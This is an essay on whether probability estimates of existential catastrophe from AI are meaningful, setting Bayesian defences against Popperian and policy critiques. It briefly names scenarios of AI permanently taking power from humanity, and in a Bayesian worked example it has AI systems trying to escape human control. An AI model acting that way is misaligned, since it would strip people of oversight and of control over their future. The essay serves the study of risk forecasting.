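# Are probability estimates of existential catastrophe from AI meaningful? Bayesian and Popperian answers

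## What is p(doom), and what is being asked when people ask whether it is meaningful?

A person's p(doom) is their stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe, meaning either human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. Disasters from which people could recover do not count, however large. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, a textbook chapter on AI safety, Grey and Segerie (2025) class the Black Death and the 1918 influenza pandemic as recoverable. Their existential cases include extinction, advanced AI systems permanently taking power from humanity, and a totalitarian regime that nobody can remove.

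According to the explainer *What is "p(doom)"?*, somebody with a p(doom) of 20% thinks that a catastrophe is 20% likely to happen. This is different from thinking it 20% likely to be inevitable, as the word "doom" might suggest.

### Where the term came from

The term "p(doom)" seems to have started with a sceptic, the programmer Tim Tyler, who used it in May 2009 in a comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning well and the long-term dangers of AI. He wondered why people had overestimated p(doom) so consistently, and suspected that they wanted attention. One of his examples was the astronomer Martin Rees, who gave civilisation even odds of surviving to 2100 in his book *Our Final Century*. "Doom" in that comment meant the end of the world from any cause. Tyler used the term again in 2010, this time about AI, in an argument over the Singularity Institute, a charity that raised money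 to make future AI safe. He wrote that anyone who wanted to know p(doom) should not ask an organisation that depends on donations for preventing it.

For more than a decade, the term was used mostly by researchers and forum users. It spread more widely in 2023, after OpenAI released its language model GPT-4 and two pioneers of neural networks, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn the public about AI. Journalists started to ask people in the field for their own estimates. The Canadian newspaper L'Express, in *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, cites a 2023 New York Times article that traced the term to a Boston programmer in 2009. L'Express credits Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and very pessimistic writer on AI risk, with popularizing it.

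A second wave came in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned and accused the leading companies of gambling with humanity's future. The L.A. Times, in *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026), reported that Evan Hubinger, who works at Anthropic on making AI systems share human values, then put the chance of human extinction from AI within the next decade above 10%. Hubinger added that the risk from current models was low, and the Financial Express, in *'AI could kill all humans'*, pointed out that the estimate was his personal view and not the company's. L'Express attributed the estimate to Coxon instead of Hubinger, and the summary above the L.A. Times article changed "the next decade" to "this decade". By October the economics writer Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, was calling the term "suddenly mainstream" and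 describing the practice behind it as making up a number.

### How far the numbers differ

In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord put the risk of existential catastrophe from AI over the next hundred years at 1 in 10, and the risk from all causes at 1 in 6. He warned that each estimate could easily be three times too high or too low. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, said in April 2024 that his figure was below 0.01%. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, spoke of a 25% chance that things go very badly.

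More recent figures are no closer together. Besides Hubinger's, they include Hinton's 10% to 20% over the coming decades, which he repeated in October 2026. Scribner (2026) reports 99.99% from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that nobody can control a superhuman AI, in *Here's how AI could kill us all*. Survey answers also vary widely. In a December 2024 survey of AI researchers, reproduced in Hanania's *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, the middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%.

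Some of the spread arises because these people are not all talking about the same event over the same period, but that can hardly explain the gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy. LeCun puts the probability of catastrophe below 0.01%, and Yampolskiy puts it at about 99.99%. Expressed as odds, their estimates differ by a factor of at least a hundred million.

The gap between LeCun and Yampolskiy reflects specific disagreements. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used a set of language models to extract the chains of reasoning in interviews from the Lex Fridman podcast, where both men had been guests. They agreed that extinction would be unacceptable and agreed about what AI could do at the time, but disagreed about how fast its abilities would grow and whether people could recover from a failure. Disagreement about existential risk among the podcast's guests also came mainly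 from beliefs about causes and from forecasts. The method covers only what people said on one programme, and the models had to supply many of the unspoken premises, though human coders checked the results for thirty speakers. Still, the study suggests that a p(doom) is often a summary of opinions about how AI will develop. Part of the dispute over p(doom) is whether the summary adds anything to those opinions.

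### What "probability" can mean

Probabilities must follow mathematical rules. For example, an event that is certain has probability 1, and the probabilities of heads and tails must add up to 1 if no other result is possible. These rules don't specify what probabilities measure, and philosophers have given three main answers to that question.

Suppose that a coin is visibly bent, that nobody has tossed it yet, and that nobody knows which side the bend favours.

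- **Long-run frequency.** The probability of heads is the share of heads in a very long series of tosses. For a bent coin that share is presumably not one half, and the way to find it is to start tossing.
- **Physical propensity.** The probability of heads is the strength of a tendency in the physical set-up, meaning the coin together with the way of tossing it. A single toss has this tendency, even if somebody melts the coin straight afterwards. Karl Popper, the philosopher of science, developed this reading in the 1950s because he wanted objective probabilities for single events.
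- **Degree of belief.** The probability of heads is how confident a person is, or ought to be, given what that person knows. The usual word for such a degree of belief, written as a number between 0 and 1, is a credence. Somebody who knows only that the coin is bent has no reason to favour either side, and can reasonably have a credence of one half in heads while being nearly sure that the frequency and the propensity are something else.

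If someone tosses the coin a thousand times and gets 700 heads, the difference stops mattering in practice. The observed frequency is 0.7, the best estimate of the propensity is about 0.7, and any sensible observer's credence in heads on the next toss will be close to 0.7.

An event that happens only once has no series of repetitions from which to calculate a frequency. In the summer of 2015, for example, many people wanted to know whether Greece would leave the euro, which no country had ever done. To use a frequency, someone first had to decide what class of event this was. Philip Tetlock, a psychologist who studies forecasting, listed failed negotiations, withdrawals from international agreements and forced currency conversions as candidates. Each class has its own frequency, and the facts about Greece don't determine which class to use.

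A propensity is no easier to establish. The state of the Greek banks and the mood among European governments may have created a real tendency towards exit, but nobody could recreate that summer to measure it. A determinist would add that the tendency must have been zero all along, since Greece stayed. A credence has neither problem. A bank that had lent money in Athens could be 30% confident of an exit and set its reserves accordingly. But another bank with the same information could be 10% confident, and it is not obvious what mistake either would have made.

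P(doom) is a probability of this last kind. *What is "p(doom)"?* states that the number expresses a subjective probability, and that a person who says 20% is not claiming that doom has followed in 20% of past cases. AI has never destroyed humanity, so no such frequency exists, but this does not refute the person's estimate.

If p(doom) were only a report of someone's state of mind, however, any sincere answer would be correct, and Yampolskiy and LeCun would no more contradict each other than two people who feel differently about flying. Anyone who wants the number to mean more than that has to explain what makes one credence better than another.

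The textbook way to measure a person's credence is with bets. Someone has a credence of 10% in an event if 10 pence seems to them a fair price for a ticket that pays £1 if the event happens. The LessWrong post *how to define p doom and why it matters* points out that this method fails for an apocalypse, because a winning ticket is worthless when there is nobody to pay out and nothing to buy. We can avoid this problem by comparing extinction with a random draw, so that someone has a credence of 10% in extinction if it seems to them exactly as likely as drawing the one red ball from an urn of ten. This comparison can distinguish a credence of 10% from one of 30%, at least for somebody whose opinion is that precise.

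### Three questions about one number

Hinton's remarks about p(doom) in August and September 2026 show how broad the word "meaningful" is. In August, Scribner reports, he told CNN that anybody who estimates such probabilities "is really just making a wild guess". In September he told the BBC that a 10% chance of extinction within a decade seemed a reasonable estimate and that assuming a risk as low as 1% would be very foolish. In the same interview, which NDTV relayed in *Could AI Kill All Humans Within 10 Years?*, he said that nobody really knew how to give a sensible estimate.

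Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chip maker Nvidia, had meanwhile complained that Hinton's figure was not based on science or research. Hinton replied in the Guardian in October. According to a summary by the Chinese news site 凤凰网, *辛顿回怼黄仁勋* (2026), he said he was not making a prediction but trying to convey that something extremely serious had a real chance of happening. He added that nobody would get into a car after hearing that it had a 10% chance of overturning.

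This looks like a man who both stands by his number and disowns it. It looks less odd once three questions come apart.

One question is about **content**, or whether the number expresses a definite opinion about a definite event. To do that, it needs a specified event, a period, and an interpretation of "probability". Hubinger's figure does fairly well because it concerns the death of all humans by about 2036. A bare "20%" does badly if the person giving it hasn't said what would count as doom.

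Another question is whether anybody can **check** that the number is a good one. The outcome won't help much. Someone who says 10% gives humanity a 90% chance of being alive in 2036, and someone who says 0.01% gives it a 99.99% chance, so survival would favour the second forecaster by a ratio of only about 1.1 to 1. If humanity does not survive, nobody will be left to check the forecasts. Any real check has to rely on something else, such as the forecaster's record on other questions or the arguments that led to the number.

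The remaining question is about **weight**: should the number influence what a person or a government does?

If a number has no content, there is nothing to check, so the questions are not wholly independent, but otherwise the answers can vary freely. Hinton is loose about what his number means and nearly denies that it can be checked, yet he wants people to act. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) describes himself as far too uncertain to argue for any particular view of the risk, but he has joined the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematical work on AI safety. He writes that if mathematicians could cut the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would exceed eight million, which is a thousandth of the world's population. He can make this calculation without knowing how large the risk is, but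 the 0.1% is a supposition, and a change in the risk is no easier to measure than the risk itself.

A number can also pass the other tests and still be useless for making decisions. A forecaster with an excellent record might put the chance of some disaster at 3%, but that figure would not help an official who could not affect the disaster or prepare for it.

### Who answers what

Bayesians hold that a rational person's credences, or degrees of belief, obey the laws of probability and change with new evidence according to Bayes' theorem. They apply this to events that happen once or never as well as to coin tosses. For a Bayesian, then, p(doom) is meaningful once someone has specified the event, and it should inform any decision that depends on the risk.

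Popperians, the followers of Karl Popper, hold that knowledge grows when people make bold conjectures and try to refute them, and that evidence never makes a theory probable. They accept probabilities for coins or radioactive atoms, but they think that attaching a percentage to a guess about the future of AI makes the guess look like knowledge. In their view, people would do better to criticise the explanation behind the guess. Popper used falsifiability, the possibility that some observation could rule a theory out, to separate science from other kinds of statement, many of which he thought were meaningful. The Popperian objection is therefore not that untestable statements are meaningless.

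Other critics do not object in general to putting numbers on unique events. In *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2026) say that forecasters are right to use numbers, and Narayanan advises a panel that collects numerical forecasts about AI. They object that nobody has derived the probabilities of AI existential risk from a tested model or method, so a government cannot use them to justify costly rules to the people who would bear the cost. They accept such forecasts as an academic exercise, and perhaps as a help to private companies.

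Narayanan and Kapoor call the lack of suitable past cases a matter of degree. On their scale, past experience is a very reliable guide to coin flips. It is less reliable for car accidents, where an insurer's estimate might shift by a fifth depending on which drivers it counts, and less reliable still for political events such as a Greek exit from the euro. It is far less reliable for extinction from AI. A Bayesian can accept all of this and still hold that a person has some credence that AI will cause extinction, and that this credence should be reasonable.

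## Which event is the number about, and on what conditions?

Two people who both give a p(doom) of 20% may mean very different things by it. One may mean a 20% chance that AI kills everybody by 2036. The other may mean that if somebody builds AI far more capable than people, there is a 20% chance that humans eventually lose control of their future, probably without dying. The second person may also doubt that anybody will build such AI this century.

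King (2024), in *Stop talking about p(doom)*, lists four events whose probability people call p(doom) and says there are about ten more. They differ mostly in what happens, by when, and what the speaker assumes about AI and about people's response to it.

### The outcome and the deadline

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) separates three outcomes. Extinction means every human is dead. Irreversible collapse means humanity has permanently lost the capacity for a viable civilisation, although some people may be alive. Permanent disempowerment means humans have lost any meaningful influence over their long-term future and any realistic way to regain it, perhaps while living in comfort.

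Extinction and disempowerment need different arguments. Anyone who predicts extinction has to explain why scattered populations in very different circumstances would all fail to survive. Disempowerment might happen without a disaster, through a long series of decisions to hand things over to machines.

A comment under *Stop talking about p(doom)* gives a hypothetical example of this confusion. Alice and Bob both think that AI will very probably disempower humanity and that it probably won't kill everyone. Alice says her p(doom) is 90% because she counts disempowerment as doom, while Bob says 5% because he counts only everyone dying. Alice then concludes that Bob considers disempowerment unlikely, when he puts it at 95% and accepts it for the sake of progress.

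Broad definitions can also include futures that sound pleasant and that many people wouldn't call doom. Nesov (2025), in *Low P(x-risk) as the Bailey for Low P(doom)*, points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk covers a future in which humanity keeps the Solar System but loses the four billion galaxies within reach. On the strictest reading of "doom", by contrast, even an AI that killed all but a few thousand people and kept those for study would not have caused it.

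The deadline matters just as much. King's examples run from five years to two hundred, and the podcaster Lex Fridman apparently means the chance that AI kills us at any time in the future. If AI brought a steady 1% risk of extinction every year, the probability of extinction would be about 10% over ten years, 63% over a hundred, and close to 100% over an unlimited future. A short deadline also changes which outcomes count, because a slow loss of control could hardly be complete in ten years.

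### Whether anybody builds it, and what people do about it

Some people give the probability of doom, and others give the probability of doom if somebody builds powerful AI. In symbols, the second is P(doom | built), where the bar means "given that". If only powerful AI could cause this kind of doom, the two are related by

P(doom) = P(built) × P(doom | built).

Someone who thinks powerful AI has a 20% chance of arriving and a 50% chance of being fatal if it does puts the overall risk at 10%. So does someone who thinks it has a 50% chance of arriving and a 20% chance of being fatal if it does. If a laboratory then announces that it has built powerful AI, the first person's estimate rises to 50% and the second's to 20%.

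An estimate may also depend on an assumption about how people will respond to the danger. In *AI Corrigibility Debate*, a November 2025 episode of his podcast Doom Debates, Liron Shapira asked two researchers for their estimates. Max Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute), said above 80% and probably below 95%. Jeremy Gillen, who used to work there, said roughly 90% to 99%. Both were assuming that companies rush ahead to superintelligence. Shapira said 50%, and explained that his estimate already combined the futures in which people pause with those in which they don't.

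Shapira may therefore be no more hopeful about the technology than Harms is. Suppose he thinks doom is 80% likely if companies rush ahead and 5% likely if they pause, and he gives rushing ahead a 60% chance. His overall figure is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05, which is 50%. These inputs are invented, but they fit what he said. According to Shapira, in *Rob Miles, Top AI Safety Educator*, Miles, who makes popular videos about AI safety, similarly says that much depends on how humanity responds, and places himself somewhere between 10% and 90%.

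### One set of beliefs, six numbers

A hypothetical person, Clara, thinks there is an 80% chance that someone builds powerful AI by 2100. If that happens, she thinks there is a 50% chance that governments and companies respond strongly to the danger. She puts the chance of an existential catastrophe by 2100 at 10% with a strong response, including a 2% chance of extinction, and at 50% without one, including a 20% chance of extinction. She also thinks a quarter of the total extinction risk falls before 2036. For simplicity, she ignores every danger except powerful AI.

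| What Clara might mean by p(doom) | In symbols | Figure |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe, if powerful AI is built and the response is weak | P(catastrophe \| built, weak response) | 50% |
| Catastrophe, if powerful AI is built | P(catastrophe \| built) = 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.5 | 30% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | P(catastrophe) = 0.8 × 0.30 | 24% |
| Extinction, if powerful AI is built | P(extinction \| built) = 0.5 × 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.2 | 11% |
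| Extinction by 2100 | P(extinction) = 0.8 × 0.11 | 8.8% |
| Extinction before 2036 | P(extinction before 2036) = 0.25 × 0.088 | 2.2% |

Clara's beliefs are the same in the top and bottom rows, but a newspaper could truthfully report her p(doom) as 50% or 2%.

Much of this problem is easy to fix by saying what the number refers to. King recommends doing so with people who are comfortable with probability. With everyone else, he would drop the numbers and say in ordinary words that the technology is risky, because he thinks an unfamiliar way of talking makes an unfamiliar claim easier to dismiss.

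### Fatalism and double counting

Harms expects doom if companies carry on as they are. But he told Shapira that probability is the wrong tool for describing a situation that people control, and a better definition wouldn't answer that objection.

Part of his worry is fatalism. Someone may be sure that unrestrained development would be lethal, and equally sure that governments will stop it. Her p(doom) is then low, and anyone who hears only the number will conclude that there is little need to stop anything, which is the opposite of her opinion. Forecasts can also influence the events they predict. For example, when the head of an AI company says publicly that no rival will ever slow down, the rivals learn that he doesn't plan to either.

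People can assign probabilities to outcomes that depend on their own choices. A smoker who is trying hard to quit can still look back at earlier attempts and put the chance of success at one in five. Most people can do so little about AI that they can treat humanity's behaviour much as they treat the weather. A president or the head of a leading laboratory can't. They need two numbers, P(doom | we slow down) and P(doom | we carry on), because a single blended figure hides the gap between them.

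Harms also worries that people count one another's opinions twice. This problem is easier to explain with odds. Under Bayes' theorem, a person's odds of doom after seeing some evidence equal their earlier odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if doom is coming divided by its probability if it isn't.

Suppose that Dana and Erik both start at 10%, or odds of 1 to 9. Dana finds evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, which takes her odds to 3 to 9, and she tells Erik that her p(doom) is 25%. Erik trusts her, adds separate evidence of his own with a ratio of 2, and arrives at 6 to 9, or 40%, which is correct given both pieces of evidence. But if Dana takes Erik's 40% for his independent judgement, she will think that he has found evidence with a ratio of 6. She will then multiply her own odds by 6 and get 18 to 9, or 67%, because she has counted her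 own evidence twice.

For this reason Harms would rather tell people his likelihood ratio than his final probability, which also depends on what he believed at the start. The two can point in opposite directions. Someone whose p(doom) has fallen from 90% to 75% has seen evidence that favours survival by a factor of three, yet "75%" sounds like evidence for doom.

Harms also distinguishes his inside view, based on his own picture of AI, from his outside view, which allows for that picture being wrong. He would give the inside view to someone averaging opinions and the outside view to someone trying to predict his behaviour. All this is a good reason to be careful about averaging the p(doom)s of people who read the same forums, but it doesn't show that any of them is wrong to have one.

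### What a rough answer still tells

Shapira replied that he needed only a rough answer to know where Harms stood. If he asked somebody how likely it was that the Earth is round, "99%" would seem sane to him. He would take a p(doom) below 1% to mean that the other person was "not even in the same zone".

Shapira has since conceded that if everybody put the risk between 10% and 90%, arguing about whether it was 30% or 70% would be a waste of time. But by his count, more than a third of his guests don't accept that range, either objecting to the question or giving a figure such as 0.1%. He cites a debate between the physicist Max Tegmark, whose p(doom) was above 90%, and the policy analyst Dean Ball, whose figure was below 0.1%. He thinks that difference largely explained why they wanted different policies.

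*In partial defence of p(doom)* recommends a similar use of the number in conversations with people who work at AI companies. It says that someone who answers "less than 1%" probably doesn't know the arguments, while someone who answers "80%" is ready to discuss what a person in that job ought to do. The post concedes that the number is not very useful between people who already know the basics.

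The test works much better at the extremes than near Shapira's dividing line. Clara would pass or fail it depending on which row of the table she read out. But only a very odd set of beliefs could produce both Tegmark's figure and Ball's. Someone might put the chance of doom at 90% without a strong response and at zero with one, and be 99.9% confident that the response will come. Or they might be nearly certain both that AI will take over and that it will leave people alive. A gap that large is almost always a real disagreement, though it may be about politics rather than machines. It tells Shapira how far the other person's view is from his, but not who is mistaken.

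### The missing baseline

Defining the response is harder than it looks. A reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay raised the problem by comparing AI with asteroids. Nobody causes asteroids, so we can estimate the risk of an impact on the assumption that people do nothing. That is also the estimate we need. If we included the chance that someone would deflect the asteroid, the risk might fall to almost zero, and it would be absurd to conclude that preparing to deflect it was pointless.

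People cause climate change, but it has a reasonably clear baseline, because a business with no incentive to cut its emissions will mostly ignore them. AI has no comparable baseline. If people do nothing, there is no AI and no risk. If they build it, they also do a good deal of safety work as a normal part of business, because customers want products that follow instructions. The reader concluded that nobody can separate the danger from the efforts to reduce it, and that probabilities are therefore useless here.

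The conclusion doesn't follow. Commercial pressure deals with the failures that customers notice. Another reader compared it to a farmer's interest in keeping livestock alive, which differs from an interest in treating them well. A forecaster could stipulate a baseline in which companies do whatever safety work is profitable and current law stays in place. Comparing two policies requires the probability of doom under each, not a baseline of doing nothing.

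The objection does show that AI has no baseline that everyone will assume without being told. Harms's condition was "charging forth", but he didn't say how much ordinary safety work that includes, so two people could accept his wording and still estimate different things.

### "Permanent" and the year 2100

No finite stretch of history can confirm that humanity has lost its prospects permanently. The claim is that at some moment humanity loses its prospects and never recovers them. Even after a thousand years under a machine dictatorship, people might still recover. A recovery wouldn't refute the claim either, because humanity might later lose its prospects for good.

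This is a problem for anyone who wants to estimate the probability by simulating many futures and counting the bad ones. Every simulation has to stop somewhere, so the forecaster needs a rule for classifying a future as doomed or not from its early part. Any such rule will misclassify some futures. Making it more accurate requires more assumptions about which losses are reversible, and two forecasters with different assumptions will be measuring different events.

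The word "permanent" makes a forecast impossible to verify but not meaningless, because an event can have a definite probability even if nobody could ever confirm it. For example, if a counter starts at zero and keeps moving forever, up one with probability 0.6 or down one with probability 0.4 at each step, the probability that it never returns to zero is exactly 20%. Watching the counter could never prove that it won't return, although once it has reached 20 the chance of a return is only about 1 in 3,300. AI is harder to forecast because we know the counter's rules, but nobody knows the rules that the future follows.

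Forecasters can avoid the problem by choosing an event with a date, such as "fewer than 5,000 humans alive in 2100". This fixes both the outcome and the deadline, and a count of the living in 2100 would settle it, at least in principle. The definition works well for extinction, and its errors are small and easy to describe. It would include a collapse to 4,000 people whose descendants rebuilt everything, and it would miss a case where a million people were alive in 2100 but none could have children. Forecasters also need to add a few words to specify that AI was the cause, and the definition leaves open whether they are assuming that somebody builds powerful AI or that people respond to the risk.

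Counting how many people are alive does not work for disempowerment, since eight billion people with no say in their future would count as a good result. A forecaster could instead pick a dated sign of disempowerment, such as no human institution being able to shut down the most powerful AI systems in 2100. People could more or less check that, but they would still disagree about whether it amounted to doom. Anyone who thought that humans might regain control in 2150 would say it did not.

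## Why do Bayesians give a probability to an event that has never happened?

Bayesians begin with the fact that people must act before they know how things will turn out. Anyone who decides how much to spend on AI safety this year is treating some futures as more likely than others. Bayesians have several arguments that a rational person's credences in such futures obey the laws of probability. None of these arguments relies on past cases, so if they are sound for credences about rain, they are also sound for credences about extinction.

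### Beliefs as betting prices

The philosopher Frank Ramsey, in 1926, and the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, in 1937, treated a person's credence as a fair betting price, at which they would be equally willing to buy or sell the bet. Ramsey counted everyday actions as bets. Someone who walks to a station is in effect betting that a train will run, and would stay at home if they doubted it enough.

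Suppose someone will pay 10p for a ticket that pays £1 if AI causes doom, and 95p for a ticket that pays £1 if it doesn't. Each price looks reasonable by itself, but if a bookmaker sells her both tickets, she pays £1.05 and gets back only £1, whether or not AI causes doom.

| | Doom | No doom |
|---|---|---|
| Ticket on doom, bought for £0.10 | +£0.90 | −£0.10 |
| Ticket against doom, bought for £0.95 | −£0.95 | +£0.05 |
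| Total | −£0.05 | −£0.05 |

She has spent £1.05 on two tickets that will together pay £1, so she loses 5p whatever happens. Philosophers call such a set of bets a Dutch book. If her prices had added up to 90p, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her, and she would have lost 10p. She is safe only if the prices add up to £1. Similar arguments support the other laws of probability, and David Lewis and Paul Teller extended the idea to changes in belief. If someone plans to respond to evidence in a way that conflicts with Bayes' theorem, a bookmaker who knows the plan can make a sure profit by offering some bets before the evidence arrives and others afterwards.

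The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* mentions two weaknesses in this argument. First, betting behaviour is an imperfect measure of belief, because a person who hates the anxiety of gambling may refuse a cheap bet on something she is almost sure of. Second, losing money is a practical harm, while a rule about what to believe seems to need a reason connected with truth. Some Bayesians answer that the loss is only a symptom of the buyer's mistake, which is to value two tickets at £1.05 when together they are worth £1.

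### Accuracy, choice and logic

In 1998 the philosopher James Joyce published an argument that doesn't involve money. He treated a credence as an estimate of the truth, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and considered how far each credence is from that value. A common penalty for inaccuracy is the square of this distance. The buyer of the two tickets has credences of 0.10 in doom and 0.95 in no doom. If doom happens, her total penalty is 0.9² + 0.95², or 1.7125. If it doesn't, her total is 0.1² + 0.05², or 0.0125. With credences of 0.075 and 0.925, her totals would have been 1.71125 and 0.01125, which are smaller in both cases. Joyce proved that for anyone whose credences break the laws of probability, there are other credences that would be more accurate whatever happens.

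The argument suits extinction well because nobody has to survive to collect anything. But it depends on how we measure distance from the truth, as Easwaran points out in *Dr. Truthlove*. If we add up the plain gaps instead of their squares, the buyer's penalties are 1.85 and 0.15, and no other pair of credences beats hers in both cases. Defenders of the accuracy argument have a good reason to reject plain gaps, because people can lower their expected penalty by exaggerating. For example, someone who is 70% confident would expect a smaller penalty if she claimed to be certain.

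The statistician Leonard Savage started from choices instead. In 1954 he proved that if a person's preferences among possible actions meet certain conditions, the person acts as if they assigned probabilities and values to outcomes and always chose the action with the highest expected utility, which is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The conditions are demanding. For example, the person must be able to rank any two actions, however outlandish, and if they prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C.

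Savage also assumed that a prize is worth the same to someone whatever else happens. Doom violates this assumption, because £100 is worth nothing to someone who has died, and this makes it hard to infer a person's probability of doom from her choices. Suppose that someone would give up at most £1,000 to remove the risk of doom entirely. She would make this choice if she thought doom was 10% likely and as bad for her as losing £10,000, but also if she thought it was 1% likely and as bad as losing £100,000.

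In 1946, the physicist Richard Cox derived the rules of probability without using bets or preferences. He assumed that a single real number can represent how plausible a statement is, given some information. He also assumed that the plausibility of "not A" depends only on the plausibility of A, and that the plausibility of "A and B" depends only on the plausibility of A and the plausibility of B supposing A. Finally, he assumed that two valid ways of working out the same plausibility must agree. Given these assumptions and a few technical conditions, the numbers can be rescaled into probabilities. E. T. Jaynes, a physicist whose writings shaped much of the Bayesianism on LessWrong, concluded that probability theory is the only consistent extension of logic to uncertain statements.

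Some theories of uncertainty reject Cox's assumption that a single number is enough. In Dempster–Shafer theory, a person uses one number for how strongly the evidence supports a statement and another for how far the evidence leaves it possible. Someone who knows little about AI could give doom 5% for support and 60% for possibility. In *Bayesian probability theory as extended logic*, Kevin Van Horn announced a theorem meant to strengthen Jaynes's case. He explained in a comment on *Probability theory does not extend logic* that the theorem doesn't assume a single number but derives it from the requirement that the extended logic keep various properties of ordinary logic. If he is right, people who prefer two numbers have to say which of those properties they would give up.

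These arguments concern only whether a person's credences are consistent with each other. LeCun can give doom 0.01% and survival 99.99%, Yampolskiy can give the reverse, and neither will break Cox's rules or be open to a set of bets that guarantees a loss.

### What evidence does to the number

Bayes' theorem shows how far a credence should move when evidence arrives. Suppose that someone starts with a 10% credence in doom and is waiting to see whether AI systems at several companies will try to escape human control this year. She thinks there is a 60% chance of this if doom is coming and a 20% chance if it isn't. The attempts happen. Her new credence is

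P(doom | attempts) = (0.6 × 0.1) / (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.06 / 0.24 = 25%.

In odds form, Dana's update multiplies a prior (the credence before the evidence) of 1 to 9 by the likelihood ratio, which is 0.6 divided by 0.2, or 3. The result is a posterior (the credence after the evidence) of 3 to 9.

If the year had passed without any attempts, the likelihood ratio would have been 0.4 divided by 0.8, or one half. She would have had to lower her odds to 1 to 18, a credence of about 5%. Before the year began, she gave the attempts a 24% chance and a quiet year a 76% chance. The average of the two possible posteriors, weighted by those chances, is 10%, the same as her prior. Under Bayes' theorem this average always equals the prior, so nobody can consistently plan to become more worried whatever the news is.

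People can easily give probabilities that contradict each other without noticing. Molly Hickman, who was working at the forecasting site Metaculus, imagined a sceptic who puts the existential risk from AI at one in a million. The sceptic also sees a 1% chance of an AI-assisted cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day, and would raise the risk to one in a thousand if the attack happened. That jump would violate Bayes' theorem. Learning that an event with a 1% chance has happened can multiply the probability of anything else by a hundred at most, which would take the sceptic only to one in ten thousand. Either the original estimate was too low or the sceptic is overreacting to the attack. Hickman meant the example to show that numbers make disagreements clearer, and her mistake supports that point, because nobody could have found it if the sceptic had gone from "very unlikely"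 to "a bit less unlikely".

### Where the starting number comes from

Every update needs a prior, and Bayesians disagree about which priors are acceptable. Subjective Bayesians allow any prior that obeys the laws of probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of someone who has seen a hundred ravens, all of them black. Depending on which coherent prior she starts with, she should become either more or less confident that the next raven will be black. In the same way, someone could coherently treat each year without a catastrophe as a sign that one is due.

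When evidence is plentiful, as with a bent coin tossed a thousand times, the starting probability often matters little. Evidence about doom is scarce, and people disagree about what it means. Someone who starts at 0.01% and meets evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 ends up at only 0.03%. Getting from 0.01% to above 50% would take nine separate pieces of evidence of that strength. If LeCun and Yampolskiy agreed on the likelihood ratio of everything they learned from now on, their odds would still differ by a factor of a hundred million, because each update would multiply both their odds by the same factor.

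Objective Bayesians want stricter rules for priors. The oldest is the principle of indifference, under which people should spread their credence evenly over the possibilities unless they have a reason not to. But the result depends on how someone lists the possibilities. Doom gets a probability of one half if the list is "doom" and "no doom", but two thirds if it is "extinction", "permanent disempowerment" and "neither", since the first two both count as doom.

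Scott Alexander's Astral Codex Ten blog post *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities* accepts that someone with no knowledge at all should say 50%, but adds that nobody is in that position. People know that the world has lasted a very long time and that most technologies don't destroy it, which suggests a low prior. They also know that AI is more likely to destroy the world than many other technologies, so they can't rely only on how rarely technologies do so. Alexander's own estimate is 20% by 2100. His reasoning explains why few people say 50%, but someone could agree with all of it and still estimate 2%.

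Shapira appeals to a more ambitious answer, which Ray Solomonoff, a pioneer of AI, developed in the 1960s. Solomonoff induction begins with every computer program that could generate a stream of observations. Each program gets a prior weight that halves with every extra bit of length, so a 100-bit program starts with 1,024 times the weight of a 110-bit program. As observations come in, we discard the programs that would have produced something else and use the weights of the rest to predict what comes next. If some computable process generates the observations, these predictions become very accurate in the long run.

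No computer can carry out this procedure, because there is no general way to tell whether a program will ever produce its next output. Shapira accepts this and says he only approximates the ideal. He compares the ideal to a chess program that looks ahead through every possible game, which would take longer than the lifetime of the universe to choose a move. Describing such a program was still progress towards programs that play well.

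The comparison is less helpful for p(doom) than for chess. Chess programmers could check their approximations by playing games, but nobody can tell whether Shapira's 50% is closer to Solomonoff's answer than LeCun's 0.01%. The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If a change of language makes one hypothesis ten bits shorter relative to its rival, its prior odds rise about a thousandfold. A long run of observations would eventually outweigh that change, but a forecast of a single event may depend heavily on the choice of language.

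### Must a belief be a number at all?

Vaden Masrani, a machine-learning researcher and a follower of Popper, rejects a premise these arguments share, that real numbers can represent a person's beliefs. He calls it the credence assumption. He points out that Cox's theorem applies only to people who accept its assumptions, so someone who doesn't think her beliefs come in numbers isn't irrational if she declines to give one. Masrani uses Bayesian statistics in his own research and objects only to applying the mathematics to opinions that no data constrain.

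Our beliefs could have numerical degrees even though we find no numbers when we examine our own minds. In *Probabilism*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz compares degrees of belief with mass. A chunk of iron can have a mass of 2 kg although no numbers are written in it. The number comes partly from a convention about units, and it describes how the iron behaves. Degrees of belief might likewise describe how a person behaves.

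The main Bayesian reply is that people's choices reveal probabilities even if they refuse to state any. Alexander illustrates this with a story that Masrani quotes in *Critical Rationalism and Bayesian Epistemology*. NASA tells the President that a saucer-shaped craft will land within a day. He has no statistical model of alien visits, but he will probably alert the military, and he won't alert banana plantations. According to Alexander, this implies that the President judges the aliens more likely to attack than to ask for bananas.

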